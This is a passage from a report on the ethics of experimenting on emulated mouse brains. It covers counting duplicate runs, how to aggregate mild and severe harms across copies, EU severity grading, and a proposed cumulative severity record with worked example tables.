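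"Counterfactuals Can't Count", a paper cited by another commenter, gives a different argument against separating live computations from recordings. If a live computation feels something and a recording of it does not, the difference must lie in what the computation would have done with other inputs. But then two programs that go through the same steps could feel different things because one contains instructions that it never executes. Most people find that hard to accept, and the same difficulty arises for Bostrom's insulated wires.

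D and E differ in the information the data contain. In D, the data determine John Smith's brain states, since a search through all the keys would eventually find the right one. In E, every possible brain state is an equally good decryption, including a happy one, so the data alone contain no information about pain. It is hard to draw a line between the two cases, because gradually lengthening the key turns D into E.

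A laboratory might encrypt its runs for security using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer carry out the whole simulation on encrypted data. The emulation then runs live, as in B, but looks like noise to anyone without the key. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a later post, treats such encryption as just an extra layer of software while the key is nearby. On that reasoning, the laboratory should count encrypted runs like any others.

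In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) distinguishes between closed and open simulations. In his theory, observers are abstract states of information that no computer can create or destroy. A *closed* simulation, which takes in nothing from outside after it starts, only displays a process that exists mathematically anyway. Neither the first run nor a replay of a closed torture simulation would therefore harm anyone, just as watching a war documentary doesn't hurt the soldiers in it. An *open* simulation, in which people intervene, can do real harm.

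On this view, an experimenter who programmed a nerve injury in advance would do no wrong, while one who pressed a button to cause the same injury might. Müller allows that a simulation may remain effectively closed after a small intervention, which makes the difference between the two cases less sharp. Still, few committees would approve a cruel experiment because the harm was programmed in advance.

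Aaronson explores a conjecture that would make every case after A harmless. Under this conjecture, consciousness requires a system to keep turning microscopic fluctuations into permanent records, as a brain may do and an ordinary digital computer does not. Such a system might be impossible to copy exactly, so the question of duplicates would never arise. He says this speculation would solve many puzzles, but he does not know whether it is correct.

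### Does it matter which copy someone deletes?

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) also proposes a rule for copies that avoids the question of experience. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be murder, because it deprives everyone else of something irreplaceable. Deleting a copy when others exist would be at worst like damaging property, since someone can restore it.

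This agrees with Sandberg's idea of partial death, in which deleting an exact duplicate loses nothing, but deleting a divergent copy loses more the longer it has been separate from the others.

The rule does not help assess pain, because hurting one of twenty identical mice destroys nothing irreplaceable, and neither does hurting all twenty if a healthy snapshot survives.

### Counting when nobody knows which view is right

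A laboratory that runs 20 instances, of which only 4 are distinct, has 20 experiences on the duplication view and 4 on the unification view. One way to handle the uncertainty is to weight the two answers by how likely each view is. If *N* is the number of instances, *D* the number of distinct ones, and *p* the assessor's credence in the duplication view (how probable they think it is), then:

*expected count = pN + (1 − p)D*

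For this laboratory, that is 20*p* + 4(1 − *p*):

| Credence in duplication | Expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 20 |

The formula is this report's own application of ordinary expected value, and no law or guideline uses it. It covers only two views, though a third is easy to add in principle. Suppose that the 20 instances form four groups of five identical runs, and that on a version of replication inferiority each repeat counts for half as much as the one before. Each group then counts as about 1.94 instances, and all four as 7.75. With credences of 40 per cent in duplication, 30 per cent in unification and 30 per cent in this middle view, the expected count is about 11.5. The halving is arbitrary, and Kent proposes no rate.

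Averaging also assumes that a unit of suffering means the same thing on each view. This is fairly safe here, because both sides agree about how bad a single run is and disagree only about how many experiences there are. Averaging further assumes that 20 equal pains are five times as bad as 4, so people who reject adding up harms across separate subjects will not accept an expected total.

Some people object to assigning a single credence to the duplication view. Aaronson distinguishes risks that everyone can quantify, like a coin toss, from what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, where reasonable people have no agreed way to assign a probability. His example is whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Someone facing this kind of uncertainty might give a range of probabilities and decline to narrow it. The truth of the duplication view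 seems at least as hard to quantify. An assessor who would say only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8 should report an expected count between 7.2 and 16.8.

Strict Bayesians, who hold that probability is the only sensible way to represent uncertainty, reply that the bets a person accepts will always reveal a single probability. Aaronson answers that this is true only if a rational person must be willing to take one side of every bet, which many people doubt. The Bayesian reply is also weaker for this question than for most, because no observation could settle a bet on whether identical pains count twice.

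An expected count can mislead even when the credence behind it is sound. If the duplication view is true, 20 mice suffered, and if the unification view is true, 4 did. With *p* at 0.5, the expected count is 12, which is not the actual count on either view. If an ethics committee had set a limit of 15 suffering subjects, the expected count would be within it, but there would be an even chance that the experiment had exceeded it. If the limit must never be exceeded, the committee should use the highest count, which is 20. The expected count is more suitable for comparing two designs that are otherwise equal.

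A researcher can sometimes reduce the expected harm without choosing a value for *p*. On the duplication view, an exact replay does as much harm as a new run of equal severity, and on the other views it does less. A replay also can't contain an unexpected severe episode, because the laboratory already knows how the run went. A researcher who only needs another measurement from a finished run should read it from saved states if the laboratory has kept them, and otherwise replay the run instead of starting a new one. A researcher who needs to know how much results vary still needs new runs, because a replay gives the same result every time.

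## Can many mild harms across instances amount to a severe one?

Many philosophers doubt that the pains of separate subjects can be added together, and this doubt matters most when a laboratory can create thousands of subjects.

Suppose a laboratory must choose between two designs. In one, a single instance of an emulated mouse spends a day in severe pain. In the other, 10,000 instances start from one healthy snapshot, and each gets a different treatment and spends a day in mild pain. These instances diverge immediately, so each counts as a separate subject whether or not identical runs would.

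Under the Directive, assessors grade each animal separately. By analogy, the first design would produce one severe use and the second 10,000 mild ones, and no number of mild uses would add up to a severe one. The first design would require a retrospective assessment because it includes a severe procedure. A government could exempt the second from that requirement.

Two other parts of the law bear on the number of animals. Article 4 requires laboratories to use as few animals as the project's aims allow. Article 38 requires the authority to weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefits before it approves a project. The Expert Working Group on Severity Classification Criteria, which drafted the severity categories in 2009, expected them to help with that weighing. But neither article explains how to combine severity across animals, so a committee comparing 10,000 mild harms with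 the value of a new painkiller has to decide for itself how much those harms amount to.

### One grade for a whole project

The legal scholar Rachel Dunn (2021), in *Brexit*, describes how Britain graded whole projects before the Directive changed British law. Inspectors first gave each protocol, or planned series of procedures, a limit of mild, moderate or substantial, based on the worst outcome for any animal in it. They then gave the project an overall *severity band* according to the proportion of animals they expected to reach each limit. If most animals were in moderate protocols, the band was moderate, even if a few animals suffered substantially.

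If one project had included both designs above, 10,000 of its 10,001 subjects would have been in mild pain. The project's band would have been mild, which would have hidden the worse-off mouse completely.

Official descriptions of the severity band differ. According to a UK Parliament briefing that cited 1999 licence figures, inspectors considered the amount and duration of suffering, the number of animals, and measures such as anaesthesia. The Home Office's 2008 application form defined the band as the overall level of cumulative suffering that each animal was likely to experience. Under that definition, adding more mildly affected animals should not have changed a project's band. A member of the public who read that a project was "moderate" could not tell whether the label described a typical animal's suffering or the project's total.

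The Animal Procedures Committee's *Final report of a LASA/APC Working Group* (2008) rejected the band as a way of reporting harm, mainly because the band was a prediction and did not indicate how severely individual animals were likely to suffer. Nine out of ten licence holders doing moderate or substantial work told the group that they already recorded, at least sometimes, the harm their animals actually experienced. The group recommended reporting one grade for each animal under the peak rule, which the Directive's system later used.

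The change fixed the problem of the hidden worst case, but it didn't replace the band with another measure of a project's total harm. Statistics that list how many animals reached each grade are more informative than a single band because they show both the one severe case and the 10,000 mild ones, but readers still have to judge which is worse.

### Headaches and lives

Philosophers usually discuss this question using examples about people rather than mice. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross asks whether it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to spare a vast number of people an hour of mild headache. He argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their results are, should accept that some finite number of headaches would be enough to justify the killing.

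His argument moves in small steps from severe harms to mild ones. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, and those are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries. The chain continues through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If each step is correct, and if "less bad than" is transitive (so that A is less bad than C whenever A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C), then one death is less bad than some number of headaches.

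Someone who rejects the conclusion must reject either a step or transitivity. Norcross thinks both are hard to do. Rejecting the step at the top of the chain, for example, means claiming that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He also points out that people accept a few deaths from higher speed limits for the convenience of many.

The argument has a gap, however. Even if enough instances of some slightly lesser harm can always outweigh a given harm, the steps down might keep shrinking and never reach a headache. Carlson (2008) also rejects the argument in *Aggregating harms* because he thinks it relies on a false assumption, and he doubts the analogy that Norcross uses to make the conclusion easier to accept.

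The opposite view is that only individuals can have complaints, so a decision should compare individuals' complaints one at a time. In a well-known example from 1998 by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

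Comparing harms strictly one individual at a time is a problem when the harms are equal in size. If one experiment puts a single mouse in severe pain and another puts 10,000 mice in the same pain, no mouse in the second has a stronger complaint than the mouse in the first, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the smaller experiment. Philosophers call this the numbers problem. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that Scanlon's solution fails, and that reasoning about individuals, properly applied, leads to counting numbers in some cases but not in others. The legal duty to use fewer animals also makes little sense unless it is worse for more animals to be in pain.

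### Adding only harms of similar size

Scanlon and the philosopher Larry Temkin are among those who have defended *limited aggregation*, the view that many lesser harms can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each is close enough to it in size. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve named one version "Aggregate Relevant Claims". On this principle, preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but preventing headaches never can.

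Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) offers a test for whether a lesser harm is "close enough" to a greater one to count against it. Your claim to avoid the lesser harm counts if, caring about yourself as much as morality permits, you could rightly save yourself from it rather than save a stranger from the greater harm. For example, you may use your own medicine to avoid becoming paraplegic even though a stranger will die without it, but not to avoid a headache.

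Most respondents in one survey shared this pattern of judgement. Of the 532 people surveyed, mainly philosophy students and academics, 63.9 per cent thought that some number of paraplegias, but no number of headaches, would take priority over one death. Another 31.2 per cent thought that no number of either would, and only 4.1 per cent agreed with full aggregation in both cases. Voorhoeve acknowledges that people with an interest in the question were probably overrepresented. The survey shows that limited aggregation appeals to people beyond the few philosophers who defend it in print, but it isn't evidence that the view is right.

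Applying the test to mice extends it somewhat beyond its original use. Voorhoeve's cases concern public money for relieving natural illnesses, whereas a laboratory causes the harm it is assessing. Mice also have no duties to strangers, so a person would have to imagine the choice on their behalf. The answer seems clear for an injection that hurts for a moment, since no decent person would avoid it if that meant a stranger had a day of severe pain. But the mild category also includes a day of aching that falls just short of moderate, which is a harder case.

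The views give these answers about the two designs:

| View | Design that does more harm | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grading each individual, as in Annex VIII | the single severe run gets the worse grade | nothing |
| Full aggregation | the 10,000 mild runs | a severe day more than 10,000 times as bad as a mild one |
| Comparing individuals one at a time | the single severe run | nothing |
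| Limited aggregation | the single severe run | mild harms large enough to count against a severe one |

Suppose an ethics committee must choose between one severe run, 100 moderate runs and 10,000 mild runs. With the usual scores of 1 for mild and 3 for severe, full aggregation makes the mild design more than 3,000 times as bad as the severe one. Even if the committee counted a severe run as 1,000 mild ones, the mild design would be ten times as bad. Limited aggregation avoids that result, but it can make the choice between two designs depend on a third. Suppose mild harms count against moderate ones but not against severe ones. With all three designs available, the mild harms are too small to count, so the committee should choose the mild design. If the laboratory then withdraws the severe design, the mild harms start to count against the moderate ones. There are a hundred mild harms for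 each moderate one, so the committee should now choose the moderate design, even though it would never have chosen the design that was withdrawn. Voorhoeve defends his principle against the general objection that it makes priorities depend on the available alternatives, but a committee would find such a reversal awkward to explain.

Despite this problem, limited aggregation is the closest match to the existing animal rules, which treat equal pain as worse when more animals suffer it but never count many mild harms as a severe one. Limited aggregation also applies to benefits, though people discuss this less. A committee that refuses to count needle pricks across 10,000 mice as a severe harm should be equally reluctant to justify one mouse's severe pain by adding up tiny benefits to millions of patients, such as a slightly better-tasting cough syrup.

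### One mouse or ten thousand?

These disputes are about adding harms across individuals. Most people find it much easier to add harms within one life. For example, they accept an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache. If the 10,000 instances are all the same mouse, the second design gives that mouse 10,000 days of mild pain, about 27 years or 14 mouse lifetimes.

Treating all 10,000 days as one animal's experience would change the verdict under limited aggregation. A subject facing 27 years of mild pain has a claim easily strong enough to count against another subject's single day of severe pain. Comparing individuals one at a time would probably also favour sparing the mouse with the 27 years. The severity grade would change less, because Annex VIII classes long-lasting mild pain as moderate. The pain would be graded severe only if it severely impaired the animal's general condition.

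Even within one life, people sometimes resist the conclusion that enough mild harm is worse than a severe harm. Norcross discusses an argument by Temkin, based on an example by Stuart Rachels, that starts with a very long life containing two years of excruciating torture. Four years of slightly milder torture seems worse, eight years of something milder again seems worse still, and so on. After 24 such steps, the life contains more than 32 million years of a sore hangnail. Yet most people would choose the hangnail over the torture, and Temkin concludes that "better than" is not always transitive.

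Norcross replies that nobody can imagine 32 million years. Two years of torture in such a life is proportionate to 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years, so the torture looks larger than it is and the hangnail looks smaller. Temkin thinks about twelve steps might be enough, which would shorten the hangnail to some 8,000 years. Emulations bring such totals closer to practice. If hardware could run 10,000 instances at 100 times real time, they would together live through 8,000 years in about three days. A committee's intuitions about such totals are likely to be unreliable, for the reason Norcross gives.

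Whether the copies count as one mouse depends partly on why the boundary between lives matters. One reason is that nobody feels the sum of pains in different lives. By that standard the instances are separate, like the reset runs in the 200 studies, because none of them has more than one bad day. Another reason is that a benefit in one life doesn't compensate for a harm in another. The patient who goes to the dentist is the same person who later avoids the toothache, but an instance gains nothing when the laboratory treats another instance well. Both reasons favour treating the instances as 10,000 individuals.

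One argument for adding harms across instances is that each instance is as closely connected to the mouse in the snapshot as a living mouse is to itself the day before. Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that personal identity consists only in such connections, and that the boundaries between lives therefore matter less than people suppose. If he is right, there is less reason to object to adding harms across copies, but also less reason to object to adding them across unrelated mice, so his view supports full aggregation in general and gives copies no special treatment.

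A human emulation complicates this, because a person might agree to be copied 10,000 times, and every copy would remember agreeing. Each could reasonably regard its bad day as part of a plan it had chosen. A mouse can't agree to anything, so the better policy for animals is to treat diverging instances as separate individuals.

Under this policy, assessors should count shared history differently for an individual and for the whole experiment. Suppose the mouse spent 30 days in mild pain before the laboratory saved the snapshot. Each of the 10,000 instances then has 31 days of pain in its past, and an assessor judging how much one individual has been through should use that figure. But the first 30 days happened only once, so the experiment's total is 10,030 days of pain, not the 310,000 that adding up the instances' histories would give.

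### Many subjects used once, or one used many times

Animal researchers face a version of this choice whenever reduction conflicts with refinement. Taking 100 blood samples from one monkey uses fewer animals than taking ten from each of ten monkeys, but it is harder on that one monkey. Article 13 of the Directive requires laboratories to prefer procedures that use the fewest animals and those that cause the least pain, but it does not rank the two requirements.

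*Developing Recommendations for Cumulative Endpoints and Lifetime Use for Research Animals* (Nunamaker, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of laboratory-animal professionals about such cases. Most of the 154 responses came from North America, and more than half came from veterinarians.

| Case | Prefer more animals, with fewer procedures each | Prefer fewer animals, with more procedures each | Other answers |
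|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 blood samples per animal, without a catheter | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| Over 10 liver biopsies per animal, under anaesthetic | 52% | 23% | 25% |

A third case described a colony that researchers use repeatedly for minimally invasive studies, and 69 per cent of respondents wanted a limit on the number of studies per animal. Many who answered "other" said it depended on the species, the study or how well the animals had got used to the procedure. One respondent wrote that researchers should aim for "minimal suffering per individual animal even in the cost of using more animals".

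Practice doesn't always follow these opinions. According to Nunamaker and colleagues, North American committees commonly let scientists operate again on an animal to repair a failed implant, which avoids using another animal but causes the first more pain. American policy otherwise discourages repeated major surgery on the same animal, and Canadian guidelines don't allow it as a way to save money. These rules cover only operations, but some specialists argue that a well-managed operation can be easier on an animal than a long series of skin biopsies or anaesthetics.

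The survey is small and records opinions rather than arguments, but the preference for spreading harm is notable because using more living animals has drawbacks that copying an emulation largely avoids. If the respondents would spread the blood samples over more monkeys despite those drawbacks, they would have even more reason to spread them over instances.

The laboratory in the example could arrange its 10,000 days of mild pain in several ways, provided that each treatment takes a day and the emulated mouse doesn't age. The grades below apply Annex VIII by analogy, assuming that the pain never stops within a run and that 100 days is "long-lasting":

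| Arrangement | Subjects | Days of pain for each | Grade for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, never reset | 1 | 10,000 | moderate |
| 100 instances | 100 | 100 | moderate |
| 10,000 instances | 10,000 | 1 | mild |

If each day hurts equally, all three arrangements are equally bad under full aggregation. On the other views, the last arrangement is the least bad because its worst-off subject suffers the least pain. Sensitisation strengthens the case for spreading the pain across instances, while habituation weakens it. Any harm that each instance must undergo before the test, such as surgery, also weakens the case, unless the laboratory saves the snapshot after the mouse has recovered.

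In animal research, reduction normally means using fewer subjects, which lowers total suffering because each animal adds its own share. Spreading harm this way raises the number of subjects from 1 to 10,000 while the total days of pain stay the same. A committee that judged the laboratory by its number of subjects would push it towards using a single mouse, the worst arrangement for the individual mouse. The committee would do better to apply the duty of reduction to the total time in pain, and ask whether the study needs 10,000 days.

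Running more instances of one emulation often wouldn't substitute for studying more animals. Researchers use many animals partly because animals differ, and 10,000 instances from one snapshot are all versions of one mouse. They can show precisely how that mouse responds to 10,000 treatments, but not whether other mice would respond the same way. Emulations of several different mice would be more informative for this, although each would require mapping another brain.

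Easy copying also removes a limit on numbers that the animal rules rely on. A laboratory could start 10,000 instances in an afternoon and another 10,000 the next day, and each would be graded mild. Under current law, the safeguard against large numbers is that a laboratory needs approval before it begins. A committee overseeing emulations should therefore approve a maximum number of instances and a maximum time in pain, and require a new application to exceed either.

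## What would a cumulative severity record for an emulation project contain, and would it work?

A committee can enforce a limit on the number of instances, or on the time they spend in pain, only if the laboratory records them. No law or guideline prescribes such a record for emulations, so the one described here is original to this report. Its severity levels come from animal law, and much of its form comes from the score sheets that animal laboratories already use.

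### What animal laboratories write down

A *score sheet* lists the signs that staff check on each animal, the points for each sign, and what to do at each total. *Hyaluronic Acid Profhilo® Alleviates Skin Inflammation and Spinal Neuroimmune Alterations*, a study of a skin treatment in mice, includes a score sheet with four signs: weight loss, appearance, spontaneous behaviour and reaction to handling. Each sign scores 0, 1, 2 or 9 points. For example, a mouse gets 1 point for losing less than 10 per cent of its weight, 2 for losing 10 to 20 per cent, and 9 for losing more. Staff do nothing if the total is 4 or less. At 5 to 8 points, they check the mouse twice a day and inject it with a glucose solution. At 9 or more, they kill it.

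A mouse that scores 2 on all four signs has a total of 8, so lesser signs can never add up to the point at which staff must kill it, but one very bad sign is enough. In effect, the sheet uses the peak rule to decide on killing and the total only to decide on extra care. The University of Zurich's *Score sheets & severity assessment* similarly recommends judging each symptom individually as well as the sum.

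These points describe a mouse at one moment and do not accumulate from day to day, so a mouse that scored 4 every day for a year would never qualify for treatment.

In *What the literature tells us about score sheet design*, Bugnon, Heimann and Thallmair (2016) found little published guidance on designing these sheets. In *One size does not fit all*, Thallmair, Duque-Correa and Heimann (2026) set out an eight-step procedure that laboratories can adapt to any species and experiment. They warn that some published sheets have fundamental flaws and that others work only in the setting they were made for.

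That warning applies strongly to emulations, because a score sheet copied from the mouse study would include signs, such as weight, that the model may not simulate. A designer would have to remove every sign the model cannot show and add signs from the simulated brain activity. The ARRIVE guidelines' *Recommended Set*, part of a checklist for reporting animal studies, also calls for details of when and how often staff monitored the animals, and encourages authors to publish their score sheets. Publishing the sheets would be especially useful for emulations, because no laboratory has experience scoring them.

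Other methods follow an animal over time. *Pain-Track* (Alonso and Schuck-Paim, 2021) plots the intensity of pain over time and marks when symptoms and treatments occur. *Adaptation of the Animal Welfare assessment grid (AWAG) model* (Cunningham, Wolfensohn and Dennis, 2025) uses the welfare assessment grid to follow laboratory rodents through food restriction, surgery and breeding. A record for emulations needs this kind of timeline more than a daily total of points.

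### Building the record

An emulation record should keep the *peak severity* that the European statistics already give for each animal, because committees know how to read it.

The record should then add the subjective time spent at each severity level, with levels that describe intensity only. Under Annex VIII of the European Union's Directive, long-lasting mild pain counts as moderate, which is reasonable when readers see only the category. But in a record that already gives the number of days, moving 49 days of mild pain into the moderate row would count their duration twice. The levels should also cover fear, hunger and frustration, all of which Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* counts as "Pain".

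Total times do not show recovery, so the laboratory should also record the longest unbroken stretch at each severity level, how long the mouse took to recover, and which sign returned to normal last.

Three entries cover what a living mouse's record would not need:

- **The snapshot and its history.** The laboratory identifies the saved state, describes any harm the mouse suffered before the save, and lists other runs started from it with their peak severity.
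- **Resets.** The laboratory gives the number of resets and the subjective time that each one erased. Those hours stay in the totals.
- **Instances.** The laboratory gives the number of instances and marks those that are exact duplicates, after comparing their states to confirm that they match.

The speed ratio also belongs in the record.

### Separating the harm from the doubt

Every severity entry should record how severe the experience would be if the emulation felt what a living mouse would. The probability that it does should go in a separate entry, with the estimator's name and reasons and the hardware used. Kent similarly assumes that emulations are conscious before asking how much weight their copies deserve.

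Suppose a committee puts the probability that an emulation can feel at 5 per cent, and the laboratory multiplies its 20 severe days by that figure. The result is one severe day, the same as for an experiment that certainly hurt one living mouse for a day. A committee should respond differently to the two cases, and might ask for better evidence about feeling in the first but has no reason to in the second. Separate entries for probability and severe days are also easier to update. If the committee later raises its estimate to 50 per cent, it can change one number without changing the history of the run.

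This arrangement does not cover an emulation that feels something unlike what any mouse feels, perhaps because the model is faulty. The European Commission's 2012 guidance recommends leaving room for free text so staff can record unexpected effects. An emulation record needs the same space, and an assessor should be able to enter "unknown" as a severity level.

### One project filled in

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a day of severe pain early in life makes mice more sensitive to touch in old age, and whether a drug can prevent this. On day 100 of a 700-day mouse emulation, researchers simulate an operation without pain relief, which causes severe pain for a day. The wound then aches mildly for 49 days while the mouse receives the drug. On the other 650 days, any discomfort is less than that of a needle prick.

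In this example, which uses invented figures, the researchers test four doses. They run each dose on five machines to catch hardware faults, so there are 20 instances but only four distinct ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of origin | healthy adult mouse, no harm before the save |
| Earlier runs from this snapshot | three, none worse than mild |
| Speed ratio and duration | 50; each instance lives 700 subjective days in 14 clock days |
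| Peak severity | severe, on day 100 |
| Subjective time at each level, per instance | 650 days below threshold, 49 mild, 0 moderate, 1 severe |
| Recovery | none between the severe day and the 49 mild days; touch sensitivity was the slowest sign, back to its earlier level by day 150 |
| Resets | none |
| Instances | 20, in four groups of five exact duplicates |
| Condition on all severity entries | the emulation feels what a living mouse would |
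| Probability that it does | 10 per cent, estimated by the ethics committee |

The project's totals depend on whether duplicates count. In the last column, the assessor gives even credence to the duplication and unification views:

| Level | If duplicates count | If they do not | At even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | 13,000 | 2,600 | 7,800 |
| Mild | 980 | 196 | 588 |
| Severe | 20 | 4 | 12 |
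| **All subject-days** | **14,000** | **2,800** | **8,400** |

The bottom row is a poor guide to harm, because little or nothing hurt on about 93 per cent of the days it counts. A committee should look mainly at the mild and severe rows.

In animal-style statistics, this project would appear as 20 severe uses. So would two other projects that also run 20 instances for 700 days each:

| Project | Category of each instance | Mild subject-days | Severe subject-days |
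|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain on day 100, then 49 days of aching | severe | 980 | 20 |
| Severe pain on day 100, then full recovery | severe | 0 | 20 |
| Severe pain from day 100 until the end | severe | 0 | 12,020 |

The third project contains about 600 times as much severe pain as the other two. If nothing could relieve that pain, the Directive's ban on lasting severe suffering would apply by analogy. Readers who saw only the category could not tell the three projects apart.

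The entry for instances also raises the question of whether the laboratory needs five copies of each dose to catch hardware faults. Two copies would be enough to detect a fault, but not to identify the faulty machine. Cutting the copies from five to two would reduce the severe days from 20 to 8 on the duplication view and make no difference on the unification view.

### Logs and replays

People who assess living mice check them only occasionally, and often at the wrong time of day. *Report of the 2020 RSPCA/UFAW rodent and rabbit welfare meeting* (Stevens, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) includes biologist Lars Lewejohann's observation that mice can seem untroubled during working hours but show signs of poor welfare at night, when they are most active. A program could check an emulated mouse continuously throughout its life.

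If each neuron in a mouse brain fired once a second on average, and the program used eight bytes to store which neuron fired and when, the firing record of a single 700-day run would take up about 34 petabytes. Many laboratories would prefer to keep only the starting state, the inputs and the random numbers, from which a computer can recreate the whole run.

An assessor who later wanted to know how the mouse had fared would then have to replay the run. If replays add to the harm, as they do on the duplication view, replaying the four distinct instances from start to finish would add 2,800 subject-days, four of them severe. Replaying all 20 instances would double the project's total. Giving the mouse pain relief during the replay wouldn't help, because the replay would no longer show what happened the first time.

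Measurement can also harm animals. Tracking the volume of a living rat's hippocampus means anaesthetising the rat for each scan, and Stevens and colleagues point out that this would add to cumulative severity.

A laboratory could avoid most replays by choosing the signs before the run and having a program record them during it. One reading per subjective minute would produce about a million readings of each sign over 700 days, which would take up very little storage. The program could also save a snapshot every subjective week, so an assessor with a question about day 400 would need to replay only a few days. Researchers who later discover a better sign of pain would still have to replay a run to apply it, unless they can calculate the sign from the saved readings.

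Some logs will be incomplete, for instance after a disk failure. One model for handling these gaps is the rule that an animal found dead counts as severe unless someone can make an informed judgement otherwise. The *Discussion paper for the purposes of promoting consistent reporting of statistical data* adds that deaths of ageing animals in long studies should not automatically count as severe, and that the assessor should consider the animal's history and its condition when staff last saw it.

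By analogy, an assessor could treat a missing hour on day 400 as below threshold if the mouse was well before and after the gap. The assessor should record a missing hour on day 100 as severe without replaying it, since a replay would probably repeat the pain only to confirm the grade.

### Are the figures falsely precise?

The total of 8,400 subject-days looks far more exact than the judgements behind it. The record should give the totals under both views about duplicates, and anyone who includes the average should state the credence used to calculate it.

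The number of simulated days is exact, because the computer counts them. The severity levels are much less certain, especially for days rated below the threshold. If one in ten of the 650 quiet days was really mild, each instance had 114 days of mild pain, not 49. Penny Hawkins of the RSPCA raised a similar worry at the meeting that Stevens and colleagues describe, asking whether repeated harms below the threshold might together cross it.

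The laboratory should therefore enter ranges, such as "49 to 114 mild days", with the reasons for them. Such a range is still much more informative than the word "severe". Welfare Footprint's *Frequently asked questions* describes a similar policy of publishing every estimate with its assumptions and uncertainty so that others can challenge it.

Adding up days is also open to the RSPCA's objection that harms do not simply add up. The record partly avoids this problem because it adds up only time, separately for each severity level. It relies on the assessor to notice sensitisation and to put a day in a higher row if an earlier injury made it more painful.

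### Can an assessor trust the signs?

Even in living animals, no single sign of welfare is reliable. *Assessing laboratory animal welfare* (2026) defines welfare as an animal's subjective emotional states, past or present, and calls assessing them essential but challenging. Repetitive behaviour such as pacing is one common sign, but according to Stevens and colleagues, it can stop increasing once an animal is under enough stress, and C57BL/6, one of the most widely used strains of laboratory mouse, seldom shows it.

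Early death is another sign. In a study of 165 female mice, 23 per cent had died unexpectedly or prematurely by about 570 days, and mice in bare cages were more likely to die this way. But mild stress may not affect survival, and stress of any severity might not affect the survival of an emulation that never ages.

Laboratories usually respond by combining signs. *Evaluation of score parameters for severity assessment of surgery and liver cirrhosis*, a study in rats, found that a combination worked better than any single sign and that the judgement of experienced staff helped too. Talbot, Tolba and Bleich (2026), in *Beyond single metrics*, also favour monitoring several signs in the home cage. Combining signs helps less if an emulation's modellers left some of them out, and staff will need years of work with emulations before they can offer experienced judgement.

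Bradley and Saad raise a more serious problem in their thought experiment about Emma, a human emulation. Her fictional developer, OpenMind, could monitor her and keep her out of brain states associated with pain in people, but she spends much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience offers no guidance. The company also has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering itself.

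A severity record could strengthen that incentive. If committees judge a laboratory by how many mild and severe days it records, engineers might gradually change the model until the signs improved, whether or not the mouse felt better. The laboratory should therefore list every change to circuits linked to pain or distress and keep the raw readings alongside the grade, so that others can regrade the run. These measures would make manipulation easier to detect, but they would not make an unvalidated sign valid, so the laboratory should record severity as "unknown" where the signs are unreliable.

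### Splitting a run to lower the grade

A laboratory could also change the grade, without changing what the mouse experiences, by saving the mouse at the end of every subjective day and calling the next day a new run. The record would go from 20 uses, all severe, to 14,000 uses, 20 of them severe, and the share of severe uses would fall from 100 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. The 49-day ache would also no longer count as a long-lasting harm, because no run would last more than a day.

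The European rules on continued use already discourage laboratories from splitting one experiment into separate studies, and a study of how early pain affects old age would clearly count as a single use with one severity grade. But in other experiments the laboratory might claim that each day was a separate study, which would be hard to disprove.

Dividing a run into shorter ones does not change the totals of subjective time, because a severe day adds one day to the severe row whether the run lasts one day or 700. It could distort the entry for recovery, however, so the laboratory should name the saved state from which each run started. If that state is the end of an earlier run, the assessor joins the two and measures the unbroken stretch across both. Naming the saved state would also reveal when a laboratory had divided 20 instances among five small projects, because all five would list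 the same snapshot.

Resetting the mouse after each day of aching is different, because no instance would then go through more than one day of aching, though the total would still be 49 days. The record should show both figures.

The record gives days and not percentages because painless time would dilute a percentage, just as it dilutes an average score.

### Is it too early?

A full cumulative record would be largely a waste of effort for a model that retains as little as Eon's fly. The record becomes useful only for models that capture how brain structure and function change with experience, which Zanichelli and colleagues state an embodied emulation would have to do.

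*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) argues, by contrast, that insect emulations offer an early chance to develop ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. It uses integrated information theory to support its claim that such emulations may well be conscious, but the theory suggests that emulations on ordinary digital computers would not be. The argument for starting early does not need that claim, because rules take years to develop.

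Animal research shows how slowly severity assessment develops. The Directive dates from 2010, its guidance on severity from 2012, and the eight-step procedure for score sheets from 2026. *The 2025 FELASA Congress in Athens*, a report on a meeting of European laboratory-animal scientists, describes harmonising severity classification as a continuing challenge. An untested scheme will not be ready if emulations of small brains arrive within a decade.

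A reasonable compromise is to let the record's detail depend on the model. For a model without circuits for pain or distress, one line explaining their absence would be enough. The full record should begin when a model has those circuits, learns from experience and stays awake for long periods. An emulated zebrafish larva would be a good first trial, because assessors could compare its record with the severity grades given to living larvae.

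### Would paperwork send researchers back to live mice?

Computer models could replace many animal experiments, as Sandberg said in the talk that IEET summarised, but having to fill in a long form and get committee approval might lead some researchers to keep using mice.

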